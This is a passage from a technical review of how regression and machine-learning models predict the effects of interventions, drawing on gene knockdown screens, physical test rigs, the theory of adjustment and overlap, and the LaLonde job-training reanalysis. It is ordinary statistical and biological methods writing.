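Long and Ha then checked how invariant causal prediction had ranked the same pairs in reverse. Eight of its ten highest-ranked testable pairs were correct. For seven of these eight, the method had also ranked the reversed pair among its top 800, and in two cases it had ranked the reversed pair higher. It apparently detected that the genes were related but not which one affected the other. No experiment had tested any of the eight reversed pairs, because Kemmeren and colleagues had chosen to knock out genes that they already suspected of regulating others. The choice of knockouts therefore determined which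 direction was tested, and the reversed predictions, which were probably wrong, did not count against the method.

Feedback loops, in which each gene affects the other, could also explain the double rankings. Long and Ha consider this less likely because invariant causal prediction is not generally reliable when the outcome is part of a loop. They do not discuss how close the paired genes are on the chromosome. Yeast gene names encode chromosome position, and in all seven pairs the two genes are close neighbours. Deleting one may disturb the other directly, so some of these hits may provide little evidence about regulation.

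To remove the advantage, Long and Ha scored only pairs in which each gene had been knocked out in an experiment, which leaves 1,479 × 1,478 = 2,185,962 pairs. If a method ranks both directions between two genes highly, both now count toward its score, so it no longer gains by failing to determine the direction. Every method did much worse on this set. Invariant causal prediction came last, and the causal Dantzig led the lasso by three correct predictions. The set is still not a random sample, since every gene in it is a suspected regulator.

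Long and Ha also simulated data of similar size, with linear effects, no hidden confounding and no loops. In one version, the outcome had one direct cause and one direct effect among 6,400 genes. When the cause was strongly correlated with the outcome, the lasso ranked it first in every run, and the causal Dantzig did so in 70 to 85 percent of runs. When the effect was much more strongly correlated with the outcome than the cause was, the lasso never ranked the cause first, while the causal Dantzig did so in 35 to 46 percent of runs. Invariant causal prediction did about as well as putting the lasso's four genes in random order. It often gave no answer, in which case Long and Ha substituted a random order. The simulation never knocked out the outcome's causes or effects, which makes it a hard test for methods that learn from interventions.

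### Which measures to report together

*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* advises researchers to interpret measures such as bias and variance together. The right combination depends on what the model is for.

Someone who wants to know how much a knockdown will change the outcome needs the predicted and measured effects in their original units, with an interval that accounts for the error in both. Relative bias is also useful for effects well away from zero. For effects closer to zero, it works better to express the error in standard deviations of the outcome. Analysts should also report how many clear effects the model predicts in the wrong direction, because squared and absolute errors don't show this.

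For deciding which genes to test next, the most direct measure is how many of the top 10 or 100 predictions are real effects, compared with random picks and a plain lasso. A rank correlation between predicted and measured changes describes the rest of the list. Both measures should leave out the targeted gene. If the model has to determine which gene in a pair affects the other, the score should use only pairs that experiments have tested in both directions.

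Analysts who predict outcomes in altered cells should report the risk on held-out control cells and the risk under each intervention, along with the median and worst risk across interventions. They should also report the risk of predicting no change and, if there are enough experimental cells to estimate it, the lowest risk that any function of the inputs could reach. In the confounded example, the risk of predicting no change (9.4) is close to the lowest possible risk (8.4), so even a perfect model of X's effect would predict only slightly better in this experiment.

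## What knockdown and laboratory experiments have found

Researchers have tested prediction models against interventions in two ways. Some train a model only on data from an unaltered system and test it on an altered one. Others train on some interventions and test on interventions, cell types or times that were not in the training data. Only the first method directly tests how a regression fitted on observational data performs under an intervention. In the second, the training data already include interventions, so confounding usually matters less and other problems matter more.

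A model can fail in these tests because of confounding or because its inputs fall outside the support of the training data. In real experiments, it may also fail because the biology changed, such as when a gene regulates different targets in another cell type, or because the measurement changed, such as when one laboratory reads more RNA per cell than another.

### Least squares on control cells

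The RPE1 data come from Perturb-seq, which delivers many CRISPR guides to one pool of cells and then measures the RNA in each cell. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* uses a processed version that covers 1,543 knockdowns and more than 170,000 cells. Which guide a cell receives is largely random, so the difference between knockdown and control cells estimates the knockdown's effect.

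In their ten-gene setup, Shen and colleagues fit the observational baseline by least squares on control cells alone and test on cells in which other genes were knocked down. When Yang and colleagues repeated the setup, a method that also trains on knockdown cells had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. The control-cell regression is therefore not the most robust choice on these data, although, as noted earlier, the choice of test knockdowns favours the other methods.

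A regression's errors on knockdown data are weak evidence of whether its slopes are causal, because a confounded regression can predict well when the knockdown acts on the confounder itself. In the earlier confounded example, the causal slope is −1 and the fitted slope is 1.7. If a knockdown lowers the hidden regulator H by 2 in every cell, X falls by 2 and Y falls by 4, because the loss of H lowers Y by 6 and the weaker repression by X raises it by 2. The fitted regression predicts that Y will fall by 3.4, while the causal function predicts that it will rise by 2. The fitted function's risk therefore increases only from 1.11 to 1.47, while the causal function's increases from 8.4 to 44.4.

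A regression with perfect causal slopes can also predict badly. If the unmeasured gene activates the outcome directly and affects none of the nine inputs, knocking it down lowers the outcome and leaves every prediction unchanged. Extrapolation may also contribute, as in the K562 test by Schultheiss and Bühlmann. Measurement noise may contribute too, because sequencing captures only part of a cell's RNA. For example, if noise makes up half the measured variance of a single input, the fitted slope is half the true one.

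The RPE1 test doesn't separate these explanations. To largely remove extrapolation, an analyst could knock down one of the nine inputs and score the regression only on knockdown cells whose inputs closely resemble those of control cells. Refitting the regression on half of those cells and testing it on the other half would then show how much of the remaining error a linear function could avoid.

### A network trained only on control cells

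The network that He and colleagues trained on control cells uses the on/off pattern of a cell's genes to predict each gene's share of the cell's total expression. It sets the share of every inactive gene to zero. On held-out control cells, the rank correlation between predicted and measured expression was 0.980 for RPE1 and 0.974 for K562.

For the knockdown cells, He and colleagues compared predicted impact scores with measured ones. A knockdown's impact is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity between the average profile of its cells and that of the control cells. When both profiles sum to 1, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For example, if three genes have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in control cells and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after a knockdown, the impact is 0.1. The rank correlation between predicted and measured impacts was 0.954 for RPE1 and 0.925 for K562.

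These correlations are very high for a model that never trained on a knockdown, but the test appears to give the network the on/off patterns of the knockdown cells, which already contain much of the response, including genes that switched off downstream of the target. A real forecast would start from a control cell's pattern and remove only the target. Impact also doesn't measure which genes changed or in which direction, so a model could rank the knockdowns perfectly and still predict the wrong changes. Cell numbers may also contribute to the correlations, because an average over few cells differs more from the controls by chance, and the same cells supply both the predicted and the measured impact.

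He and colleagues compared the predicted and measured change of each gene in two mouse datasets with real knockouts. The rank correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across four groups of cells. This score is more informative, but both changes use the same control average as their baseline. If that average is too low for a gene by chance, both changes come out too high, which inflates the correlation.

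The researchers did make real forecasts in simulated networks of 100 genes. They switched off one gene in a cell's pattern and compared the prediction with a rerun of the simulation. The rank correlations between predicted and true impacts ranged from 0.915 to 0.97. But the simulation switched off a random fifth of the genes in every training cell and kept them off. The training data therefore amounted to a randomised experiment with about 20 knockouts per cell, which removes the confounding that a real on/off pattern may contain.

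When He and colleagues trained the network on RPE1 cells and tested it on K562 cells, the rank correlation of impacts fell to 0.15. They attribute this to different regulatory networks in the two cell types, but different on/off patterns or differences between the screens could also explain it. If the RPE1 network also failed on K562 control cells, that would show that the problem does not depend on the knockdowns.

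### A light tunnel with known physics

The cause of a failure is much easier to find in a machine whose wiring is known. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices built for this purpose, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel. The light tunnel has a lamp at one end with adjustable red, green and blue brightness. Its light passes through two polarising filters, and sensors measure the infrared and visible light before, between and after the filters.

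In one task, Gamella and colleagues used linear regression to predict the first sensor's infrared reading. They fitted the regression by least squares on 100 observations, using five different sets of inputs. One set contained the three lamp settings, which cause the reading. Another added the same sensor's visible-light reading, and a third contained only sensor readings. They then tested each regression on 1,000 new observations from the training conditions and 1,000 from each of several interventions.

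The regression on the three lamp settings was the most stable across all conditions. Regressions that included non-causal readings predicted better under the training conditions but did worse when an intervention affected those readings. This physical system shows the same trade-off as the simulated examples in earlier sections.

Two of the interventions show especially clearly why the regressions fail. One changes the exposure time for the first sensor's visible-light reading, which alters that reading but not the infrared reading. Any regression that predicts the infrared reading with a nonzero slope on the visible-light reading will therefore be wrong. The other rotates a filter, which changes how much light reaches the last sensor but not the first. In both cases, the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same, and the slope is wrong even within the training range.

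In the wind tunnel, a change in how air pressure was measured made a model fail. A neural network had learned to predict the position of a hatch from 4,000 curves of air pressure, recorded while a fan briefly sped up. It failed when the barometer's oversampling rate, the number of raw readings it combines into each measurement, was changed from 4 to 8, although the hatch and the air had not changed.

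Researchers can tell these explanations apart in the chambers because they know which setting they changed and what it affects. Gamella and colleagues warn that a method that succeeds in such a simple system may still fail in a more complex one. It is safer to generalize from a failure, since there is little reason to trust a method on cells if it fails where its assumptions are easy to check.

### Predicting knockdowns missing from the training data

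The remaining studies train models on data that include at least some interventions. If the model's input is the name of the gene that was knocked down, the random assignment of guides removes most of the confounding. The model then has to predict the effect of knocking down a gene that was never knocked down in the training data. This is a support problem because the training data lack that intervention, though expression levels may still lie within their usual range.

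Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested several deep networks against simple baselines on this task. Some of the networks were foundation models, which learn from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular dataset. One baseline always predicts the average expression across the training perturbations. Another is a linear model that represents each measured gene and each perturbed gene with ten numbers and learns how the two sets combine.

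For a gene missing from the training knockdowns, the linear model derives the ten numbers from how that gene's expression changed when other genes were knocked down. This assumes that genes that respond alike also have similar effects, which need not be true. Even so, no deep network consistently did better than this model or the average on two knockdown datasets from K562 cells and one from RPE1 cells.

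Other comparisons have produced similar results. *Systema* found that simple averages over perturbed cells did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also reports a simple baseline that outperforms the leading deep networks. The paper that introduced GEARS, one of the networks tested, had reported that GEARS outperformed its chosen baselines, including one that predicted no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of the comparisons in the original papers were too easy. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, treats the question as open because foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks.

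Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made the linear model consistently better than all the others by taking the numbers describing each perturbed gene from knockdowns of the same gene in the other cell line. They used K562 data to predict RPE1 and the reverse. Pretraining on large collections of cells without knockdowns gave only a small benefit, which suggests that the lack of knockdown data was a major obstacle.

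Biological differences between the two cell lines also seem to limit accuracy, because the predictions were better for genes that behave similarly in both. The benchmark doesn't show how much failed knockdowns contributed to the errors, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues kept perturbations that had not changed the expression of their own target gene and so may not have worked.

### When effects simply add up

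Predicting the combined effect of two perturbations can be easier than predicting the effect of a new one. Suppose a gene's expression is 10 in control cells, 8 when gene A is perturbed and 7 when gene B is perturbed. The additive baseline adds both changes, −2 and −3, to the control value and predicts 5 for the pair. It needs data on both single perturbations but none on any pair.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested the additive baseline on K562 cells in which CRISPR had raised the expression of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained deep networks on all the single perturbations and half the pairs. On the other half, every network had a substantially higher error than the additive baseline. The full dataset contained 5,035 clear departures from additivity among about 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the networks found these departures better than a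 baseline that predicted no change from control cells. The networks mostly predicted combined effects smaller than the sum of the single effects and rarely identified cases where the combined effect was larger.

Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, report a case in which a black-box model does well. One of their two test systems is a simulated DREAM network of ten genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. The training data come from the unaltered system and from each of ten single interventions, and the test data cover all 45 pairs of those interventions. The black-box model, XGBoost, is an ensemble of decision trees that predicts the outcome from which interventions are active, without using expression levels or a causal graph.

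XGBoost did surprisingly well on the DREAM data, with almost the same results as linear regression. The training data contained no pairs of interventions and so gave it little information about how two interventions interact, so near-additive predictions are to be expected. These predictions are accurate if the true effects are also close to additive.

The second system was based on measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human cells. The interventions' effects were less additive in this system, and XGBoost had more difficulty with it. The training data covered the unaltered system and four single interventions, and the test covered the other 11 combinations. Methods that made assumptions about which variables each intervention acts on could do better there.

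Confounding, changed biology and measurement differences cannot explain the weaker result on the second system, because Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues imposed the interventions themselves and generated every outcome from a fitted simulator that stayed the same between training and test. That leaves the combinations of interventions missing from the training data as the main explanation. The success on DREAM doesn't show that an observational regression would succeed, because the training data already contained each intervention on its own.

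Structural assumptions did not always help either. One method based on them, which reweights the training data to resemble the test condition, did poorly on DREAM. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues suggest that the knockdowns may have shifted the data so far that data from different conditions barely overlapped.

### A locked test across three screens

In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) fixed their models, controls and decision rules before looking at the test results. They trained on knockdowns of 140 genes in human embryonic stem cells, used 49 more genes to choose the models, and tested on 93 others. They then applied the same models, without further training, to the RPE1 and K562 screens.

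Geneformer, a foundation model, turns each cell's gene expression into 768 numbers. Shoeibi and Yousefi averaged these numbers over the cells with a given knockdown and subtracted the control average. Their main model uses the result to predict how strongly the knockdown changed the expression of its target gene. Because the input comes from cells after the knockdown, this tests whether the model can recognise a strong knockdown, which should be easier than forecasting one.

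| Input | R² on new genes, stem cells | Rank correlation, RPE1 | Rank correlation, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer numbers | 0.150 | −0.139 | −0.267 |
| Compressed expression data | 0.039 | −0.156 | −0.264 |
| Random numbers | −0.015 | −0.034 | 0.032 |

In stem cells, using the Geneformer numbers instead of random numbers raised R² by about 0.16. On the outside screens, the model tended to rank strong knockdowns below weak ones, and it ranked them worse than the model that used random numbers. The compressed expression data gave nearly the same negative correlations without Geneformer, so Geneformer is not the specific cause.

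Cell counts explain much of the apparent signal within the stem-cell screen. Each knockdown's score comes from a statistical test that compares its cells with controls, and the same effect gives a larger test value when there are more cells. For example, if a knockdown lowers a gene's expression by half a standard deviation, the difference from a large control group is about 2 standard errors with 16 cells and about 4 with 64. The rank correlation between cell count and score was 0.705. On the genes used for choosing models, cell count alone gave an R² of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for four measures of the overall size of the expression change. Adding those four measures to cell count raised R² by only 0.002.

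Cell count is thus a confounder in the stem-cell data. It affects both the score and the input, because an average over few cells is noisier and tends to lie further from the controls. A model could therefore learn that a large departure from the controls means a low score. For the outside screens, Shoeibi and Yousefi computed every score from the same number of cells, so a large departure is more likely to mean a strong knockdown. The learned rule could then rank the knockdowns backwards. They mention the dependence on cell count as a possible explanation but chose not to test it after seeing the results.

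The design rules out some explanations. All three screens use the same definition of the score, and removing the few outside knockdowns whose target genes also appeared in the stem-cell training set did not change the conclusions. But the outside screens differ from the stem-cell screen in cell type, cells per knockdown and how the control average was calculated. The study cannot determine how much each difference contributed, or whether the inputs lay outside the support of the training data.

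Some information carried over. After adjustment for cell count, the largest change in any single gene correlated with the score at 0.38 in stem cells, 0.24 in RPE1 and 0.36 in K562. These are only associations, but they suggest that the negative transfer depends partly on how researchers summarise the cells.

### A label that could create the failure

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) used data on Cas13d, a CRISPR enzyme that cuts RNA, to test whether predictors transfer between cell lines and over time. The researchers had no direct measurement of how well each knockdown worked, so as a substitute they gave each of 251,955 RNA transcripts a label based on its response in the human cell line HEK293FT on day 7 minus its response on day 2. The inputs were the transcript's abundance and its rank among the other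 transcripts.

The table shows R² and rank correlation for ridge regression. Shoeibi and colleagues built the labels for the last column from different transcripts than those used in the test.

| Training data → test data | Original labels | Separate transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT day 2 → HEK293FT day 2 | 0.356; 0.442 | 0.051; 0.205 |
| K562 day 2 → HEK293FT day 2 | 0.331; 0.399 | −0.227; −0.205 |
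| HEK293FT day 2 → HEK293FT day 7 | −0.145; 0.008 | 0.006; 0.064 |

With the original labels, the model transferred fairly well between cell lines but failed completely to transfer across time. Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the relation between the inputs and the label changes over time, and that the overall pattern is the same with the stricter labels. But with the stricter labels, the model no longer transferred well between cell lines, and did worse there than across time.

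The failure over time could come entirely from how the original labels were built. Suppose each transcript's day 2 abundance equals its day 7 abundance plus independent noise, and the label is day 7 abundance minus day 2 abundance. The label then equals minus the noise, so it correlates negatively with day 2 abundance and not at all with day 7 abundance. The measured rank correlations were −0.468 for day 2 and −0.001 for day 7. Noise amounting to about a fifth of the day 2 variance could produce roughly this pattern, even if knockdowns worked identically on both days.

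Noise specific to the HEK293FT samples can't explain everything, because day 2 abundance in K562 also correlated with the label, at −0.282. The day 2 samples could have shared an early biological response or an effect of how the laboratory prepared them, and the design does not separate the two. Shoeibi and colleagues also gave the model an indicator of the cell line and day. This changed nothing, because each model trained on only one cell line and day and could not learn from an indicator that never varied.

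### Transfer between cell types

Each transfer failure in the previous studies involves one or two pairs of cell types. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets, which include gene perturbations, drugs and immune stimulation. They found no method that consistently transferred responses to new cell types.

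For unseen gene perturbations in the same cell type, the correlation between predicted and measured expression levels exceeded 0.95 on most datasets. As the previous section explained, predicting no change can also produce a correlation this high. Most methods did poorly at finding which genes had changed. The exception was PerturbNet, which predicts a whole population of perturbed cells. Its lists of the most changed genes overlapped with the measured lists by 56 percent on average. Methods scored lower on such measures when effects were weak, partly because noise hides weak effects in the experimental data.

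Li and colleagues also give evidence that distance from the training data does not fully explain poor transfer. Transfer generally worked best between cell types with similar expression before the intervention, but there were clear exceptions. Responses to a bacterial molecule transferred well between species despite large differences in starting expression, because the immune response is similar across them. In one drug dataset, transfer was poor even though the starting states were close, which Li and colleagues attribute to varied drug effects and large differences between cells in the same group.

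They recommend that future experiments include all four combinations of similar or different starting states and similar or different responses. If a method fails when the starting states are similar but the responses differ, the likely cause is a change in the biology. If it fails when only the starting states differ, that would suggest a support problem.

Linear models can transfer well if they have some data from the new cell type. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) describe each knockdown by a short list of numbers shared across cell lines. They use knockdowns measured in a new line to fit how strongly each number affects each gene there. Averaged over four lines, the correlation between predicted and measured changes for the remaining knockdowns was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for an earlier linear method. They used separate halves of the control cells to calculate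 the predicted and measured changes, so that shared noise would not inflate the correlation.

Averaging each knockdown's effect over the other cell lines gave a correlation of 0.32 without any knockdowns from the new line. A version of the method for small datasets reached 0.355 with ten knockdowns from the new line. Knockdown effects are therefore partly the same across cell lines, and a few experiments in the new line improve the predictions.

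Sharma and Zelezniak also studied the reverse problem of identifying the perturbed gene from a cell's expression. On new cell lines, their linear method placed the right gene in its top ten 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a deep network. The deep network did better, by 75 to 44 percent, when its training data included cells from the same donor under another condition. More flexible models may therefore have an advantage when the new setting closely resembles the training data.

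Measurement noise can make transfer appear to fail even when the biology is the same. Sharma and Zelezniak checked for this in a separate experiment that activated 1,833 transcription factors in two cell types. They split the guides for each factor into two sets and tested whether they could identify the factor by matching its effect in one set to its effect in the other. This did not work in either cell type for 1,720 factors, and only 8 of those could be identified across cell types. For the rest, the failure to transfer is weak evidence that the biology differs, because their effects were not reproducible within either cell type.

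Of the 33 factors identifiable within both cell types, 25 were also identifiable across them. The other eight had reproducible effects within each cell type, but those effects did not match between the two, so these factors are the best candidates for a real biological difference between the cell types.

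## When adjustment and overlap let an observational regression answer a causal question

A regression fitted on observational data can correctly predict the effect of setting a variable X when four conditions hold:

- The inputs include every confounder of X and the outcome.
- X does not affect any of the other inputs.
- Every kind of unit has some chance of receiving each value of X being compared. This is the overlap condition.
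- The fitted function is accurate at the input values where the analyst uses it.

Economists call the first condition unconfoundedness. It means that, among units with the same measured inputs, a unit's actual value of X is unrelated to the outcome the unit would have had at any given value of X.

### The adjustment formula

In the confounded example, where a hidden regulator H raises both genes, the fitted slope is 1.7 and the causal slope is −1. Suppose the analyst now measures H. Setting X does not change H, so the average outcome after the intervention is an average over the values of H found in all cells:

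E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_H[ E[Y | do(X = x), H] ].

Among cells with the same H, X varies only through its own noise, which has no connection to the other influences on Y. It therefore makes no difference whether a cell had the value x anyway or somebody put it there, and ordinary conditioning can replace the do:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_H[ E[Y | X = x, H] ].

This is the adjustment formula, and an analyst can estimate everything on its right-hand side from observational data. In the example, the inner average is −x + 3H. Since H averages zero over all cells, the result is −x, which has the correct slope of −1.

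The ordinary regression function gives 1.7x because it averages the same expression over only the cells with X = x, and this restriction causes all of the bias.

With a linear model, the analyst can regress Y on both X and H. The slopes are −1 on X and 3 on H, and the mean squared error falls from 1.11 to 0.3. But with 100 cells, the standard error of the slope on X rises from 0.11 to about 0.17, because only a tenth of the variance in X remains after accounting for H.

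In *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) express the effect of a binary treatment on a given kind of unit as the difference between two regression functions, one for treated units and one for controls. Averaging this difference over all units gives the average effect.

### Inputs to leave out

Adding more inputs does not always help. If X drives another gene that in turn drives the outcome, adjusting for that gene removes the part of X's effect that passes through it. In the earlier chain, this adjustment changed the estimate from the total effect of 7 to the direct effect of 1.

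Adjusting for an input that comes before X can also make the estimate of X's effect worse. Suppose the analyst cannot measure H but can measure U, the part of X that does not come from H. Among cells with the same U, all the variation in X comes from H. Adding U to the regression therefore moves the slope from 1.7 to 2, further from −1, even though U predicts X and cannot be a result of it. The mean squared error still falls, from 1.11 to 0.3. Adjusting for both H and U leaves no variation from which to estimate the effect of X, because together they determine X exactly. Johansson and colleagues also note that adjusting for some variables can add bias or variance even when the data include all confounders.

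### Common values in rare combinations

Setting X to −1 gives many cells a value that is rare among cells with the same H. About 16 percent of control cells have an X at least that low, which is one standard deviation below the average, but nearly all of them also have a low H. Among cells with the same H, X has a standard deviation of only √0.1 ≈ 0.32. For cells with H = 0, the value −1 is therefore more than three standard deviations below the mean, and only about one such cell in 1,300 has an X that low. A sample of 10,000 cells contains about 840 with H within 0.1 of zero, and on average fewer than one of them has X at or below −1.

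The overlap condition still formally holds, because a normally distributed variable can take any value. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) calls this a practical violation, in which the data lack values that are possible in principle. In a structural violation, the intervention is impossible for some units.

The regression on X and H fills the gap by extending a plane, which works in the example because the true function is a plane. Now change the outcome slightly:

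Y := −X + 3H + (X − H)² + N.

The new squared term raises Y when X moves away from its regulator, H. In control cells X and H stay close together, so the linear regression still has slopes of −1 and 3, and its mean squared error rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. When someone sets X to −1 in every cell, the regression predicts an average outcome of 1.1, but the true average is 2.9 because the intervention moves X away from H in most cells. The prediction misses most of the change even though the model includes every confounder and X stays within its usual range. An analyst with a large sample could find the squared term by testing for it, but the model's overall accuracy gives little reason to run that test.

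### Weighting by a density ratio

Another way to adjust is to give more weight to cells that are rare in the observational data but would be common under the intervention. If units of some kind have a one in four chance of treatment, each treated unit of that kind counts four times, once for itself and once for each of three untreated units. This chance of treatment, given the measured inputs, is called the propensity score.

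The general rule uses the ratio ρ of the probability density under the intervention to the density in the observational data. For any quantity f,

average of f under the intervention = average of f × ρ in the observational data.

Mahadevan (2026) stresses in *Causal Density Functions* that this identity is classical and does not itself show what the intervention does. Learning the intervention's effect requires an experiment or assumptions such as unconfoundedness.

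Suppose the intervention randomises X without changing its overall distribution. The distribution of H and the response of Y to X and H stay the same, so they cancel from the ratio, leaving

ρ = p(x) / p(x | h).

A cell with X = −1 and H = −1 gets a weight of 0.19, and one with X = −1 and H = 0 gets a weight of 28. The rare cells dominate the estimate, and here the weights have infinite variance.

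Small shifts in X are easier to handle because more information remains after weighting. The effective sample size measures how much remains. It equals the number of cells divided by the average squared weight, which is exp(a²/0.1) for a shift of a.

| Shift in X | Average squared weight | Effective size of a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 9,048 |
| −0.3 | 2.5 | 4,066 |
| −0.6 | 37 | 273 |
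| −1 | 22,026 | 0.5 |

A shift of one overall standard deviation leaves less information than a single ordinary cell provides. These weights also assume known densities. Johansson and colleagues point out that when propensities are estimated, small errors in values near zero cause large errors in the weights.

A hard intervention on a continuous variable has no ordinary density ratio. Under do(X = −1), every cell has X exactly equal to −1, a value with probability zero in the observational data, so the ratio would have to be infinite there and zero everywhere else. An analyst can instead weight towards a narrow range of values around −1, or use the adjustment formula with a regression that uses data from nearby values.

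### Responses to weak overlap

With a yes-or-no treatment, analysts usually handle poor overlap by trimming, which drops units whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. The estimate then applies only to the units they kept. If the question is about the effect on treated units alone, the scores just need to stay below 1, because only the treated units need comparable units in the other group.

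For continuous variables, Bao and Schomaker measure the problem with a non-overlap ratio. For each kind of unit, they find the region of most likely X values that contains, say, 95 percent of the probability. The non-overlap ratio at a target value is the share of units whose region excludes that value. In the confounded example, the region contains the values within 0.62 of H.

They then switch to a different quantity, the feasible dose-response curve. It gives the average outcome at each target value when every unit receives that value if it is supported for that unit, and the nearest supported value otherwise. They compare this curve with a trimmed curve, which drops the unsupported units. The table shows both curves for the original confounded example.

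| Target for X | Non-overlap ratio | Average Y if every cell reaches the target | Feasible curve | Trimmed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.42 | −1.61 |
| −2 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.59 | −3.27 |

The feasible curve has the right direction but flattens out because most cells do not reach the target. With a target of −1, the average X reaches only −0.42. The curve correctly describes an attempt to lower X within the range the data support, but a reader who took it for the effect of reaching the target would underestimate that effect.

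The trimmed curve is more misleading. Each entry is the correct average for the cells it covers, but those cells change with the target. Cells that support −2 have a much lower H than cells that support 0, so reading down the column gives a slope of about 1.6, almost the confounded slope of 1.7. To compare 0 with −1, the analyst should keep only the cells that support both values, which are about 9 percent of all cells. The effect among them is exactly 1.

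Bao and Schomaker apply the method to children with HIV who took the drug efavirenz. They ask how the drug's concentration in the blood affects the chance that the virus remains detectable. A child who breaks the drug down slowly may never reach a low concentration, and one who breaks it down quickly may never reach a high one. Among 83 children with complete data, the non-overlap ratio was close to zero between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L and rose outside that range. The feasible and standard curves were similar in the middle and diverged at the extremes.

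In their simulations, the feasible curve had lower error than the standard one where overlap was weak. Part of this advantage comes from scoring each estimate against its own target. The feasible target is easier to estimate because it avoids the values with little data.

An analyst can keep the original question by reporting bounds instead of a single number. Suppose a concentration is supported for 70 percent of children, and 20 percent of these would have a detectable virus at that concentration. Nothing is known about the other 30 percent, so the rate among all children lies between 14 percent, if none of them would have a detectable virus, and 44 percent, if all of them would. The width of this interval shows how much a single estimate would depend on the model.

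Penalising extrapolation is a compromise between these approaches and an unrestricted regression. Many regression predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes, and in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026) treat negative weights as a sign of extrapolation. The earlier line through outcomes of 8 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6 predicts 3 × 8 − 2 × 9 = 6 at x = 0. Positive weights that add up to 1, like those of a random forest, would keep the prediction between 8 and 9. Matching and propensity weighting also use only positive weights, but least squares allows negative ones.

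Arbour and colleagues let the analyst choose a point between these extremes. Their bound on the error has one term for how poorly the weighted data match the target, one for the negative weights, and one for noise. If the function's slope never exceeds a, the second term is 2a times a sum over the negatively weighted points, where each point contributes the size of its weight times its distance from the centre of the data. In the example, with the centre at 5, this comes to 2a × 2 × 1 = 4a.

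The analyst has to supply a, as with the earlier limit on the slope. The true value at x = 0 is 0, so any compromise between 6 and 8 would be wrong here. The penalty is more useful for checking sensitivity. The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the function if it changes greatly as the penalty increases.

### Job training: adjustment against an experiment

In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether adjustment could reproduce the result of a randomised experiment that had offered job training to people with very poor employment prospects. He kept the trained participants but replaced the randomised controls with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). He used regression to adjust for differences between the two groups. For men, the experiment showed a gain of $886 in yearly earnings, while the adjusted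 survey comparisons often showed large losses.

The groups had little in common. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores on a subset of men with an extra year of earnings data, and their estimates came close to that subset's experimental benchmark of $1,794.

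In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) reanalysed this subset with ten estimators, including regression, matching, weighting and machine learning. They also built trimmed samples with better overlap and calculated a new experimental benchmark for each trimmed sample.

| Comparison group | Experimental benchmark | Unadjusted difference | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
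| CPS, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | all positive, several near the benchmark |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | close together, around the benchmark |
| PSID, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | from $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | all negative |

Trimming made the methods agree with each other, and their estimates also matched the experiment when they used the CPS group. With the PSID group, the methods agreed in estimating a loss, but too imprecisely to rule out the benchmark. The $1,794 benchmark is also imprecise. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) gives it a 95 percent interval of $479 to $3,110, so an estimate can be far from the true effect and still appear to match the benchmark.

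*Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) attributes LaLonde's negative result to the lack of overlap. That explains why the methods disagreed so widely, but a second test by Imbens and Xu suggests that overlap was not the only problem. They repeated the analysis with 1975 earnings as the outcome. The training came later, so its true effect on those earnings is zero. The experimental comparison estimated an effect close to zero, but every adjusted survey comparison estimated a large loss, even after trimming.

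This placebo test had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment. The failure may mean only that those earnings are an essential control, which the main analysis did include. It may also mean that the groups differed in something nobody measured, such as perseverance, in which case the good match with the CPS group was partly luck. Imbens and Xu's results for LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, also suggest this, because most adjusted estimates were negative even with good overlap.

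The match in average effects also did not extend to individual participants. In the full CPS comparison, their estimated effects ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment. Anyone who used the CPS estimates to decide whom to train would have made poor choices.

### A software feature tested both ways

A newer comparison avoids the most severe overlap problems. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices, while users of other, similar devices could switch it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used the first group as a benchmark for adjusted estimates from the second. The outcomes were a general measure of performance and a specific measure that the feature was meant to change.

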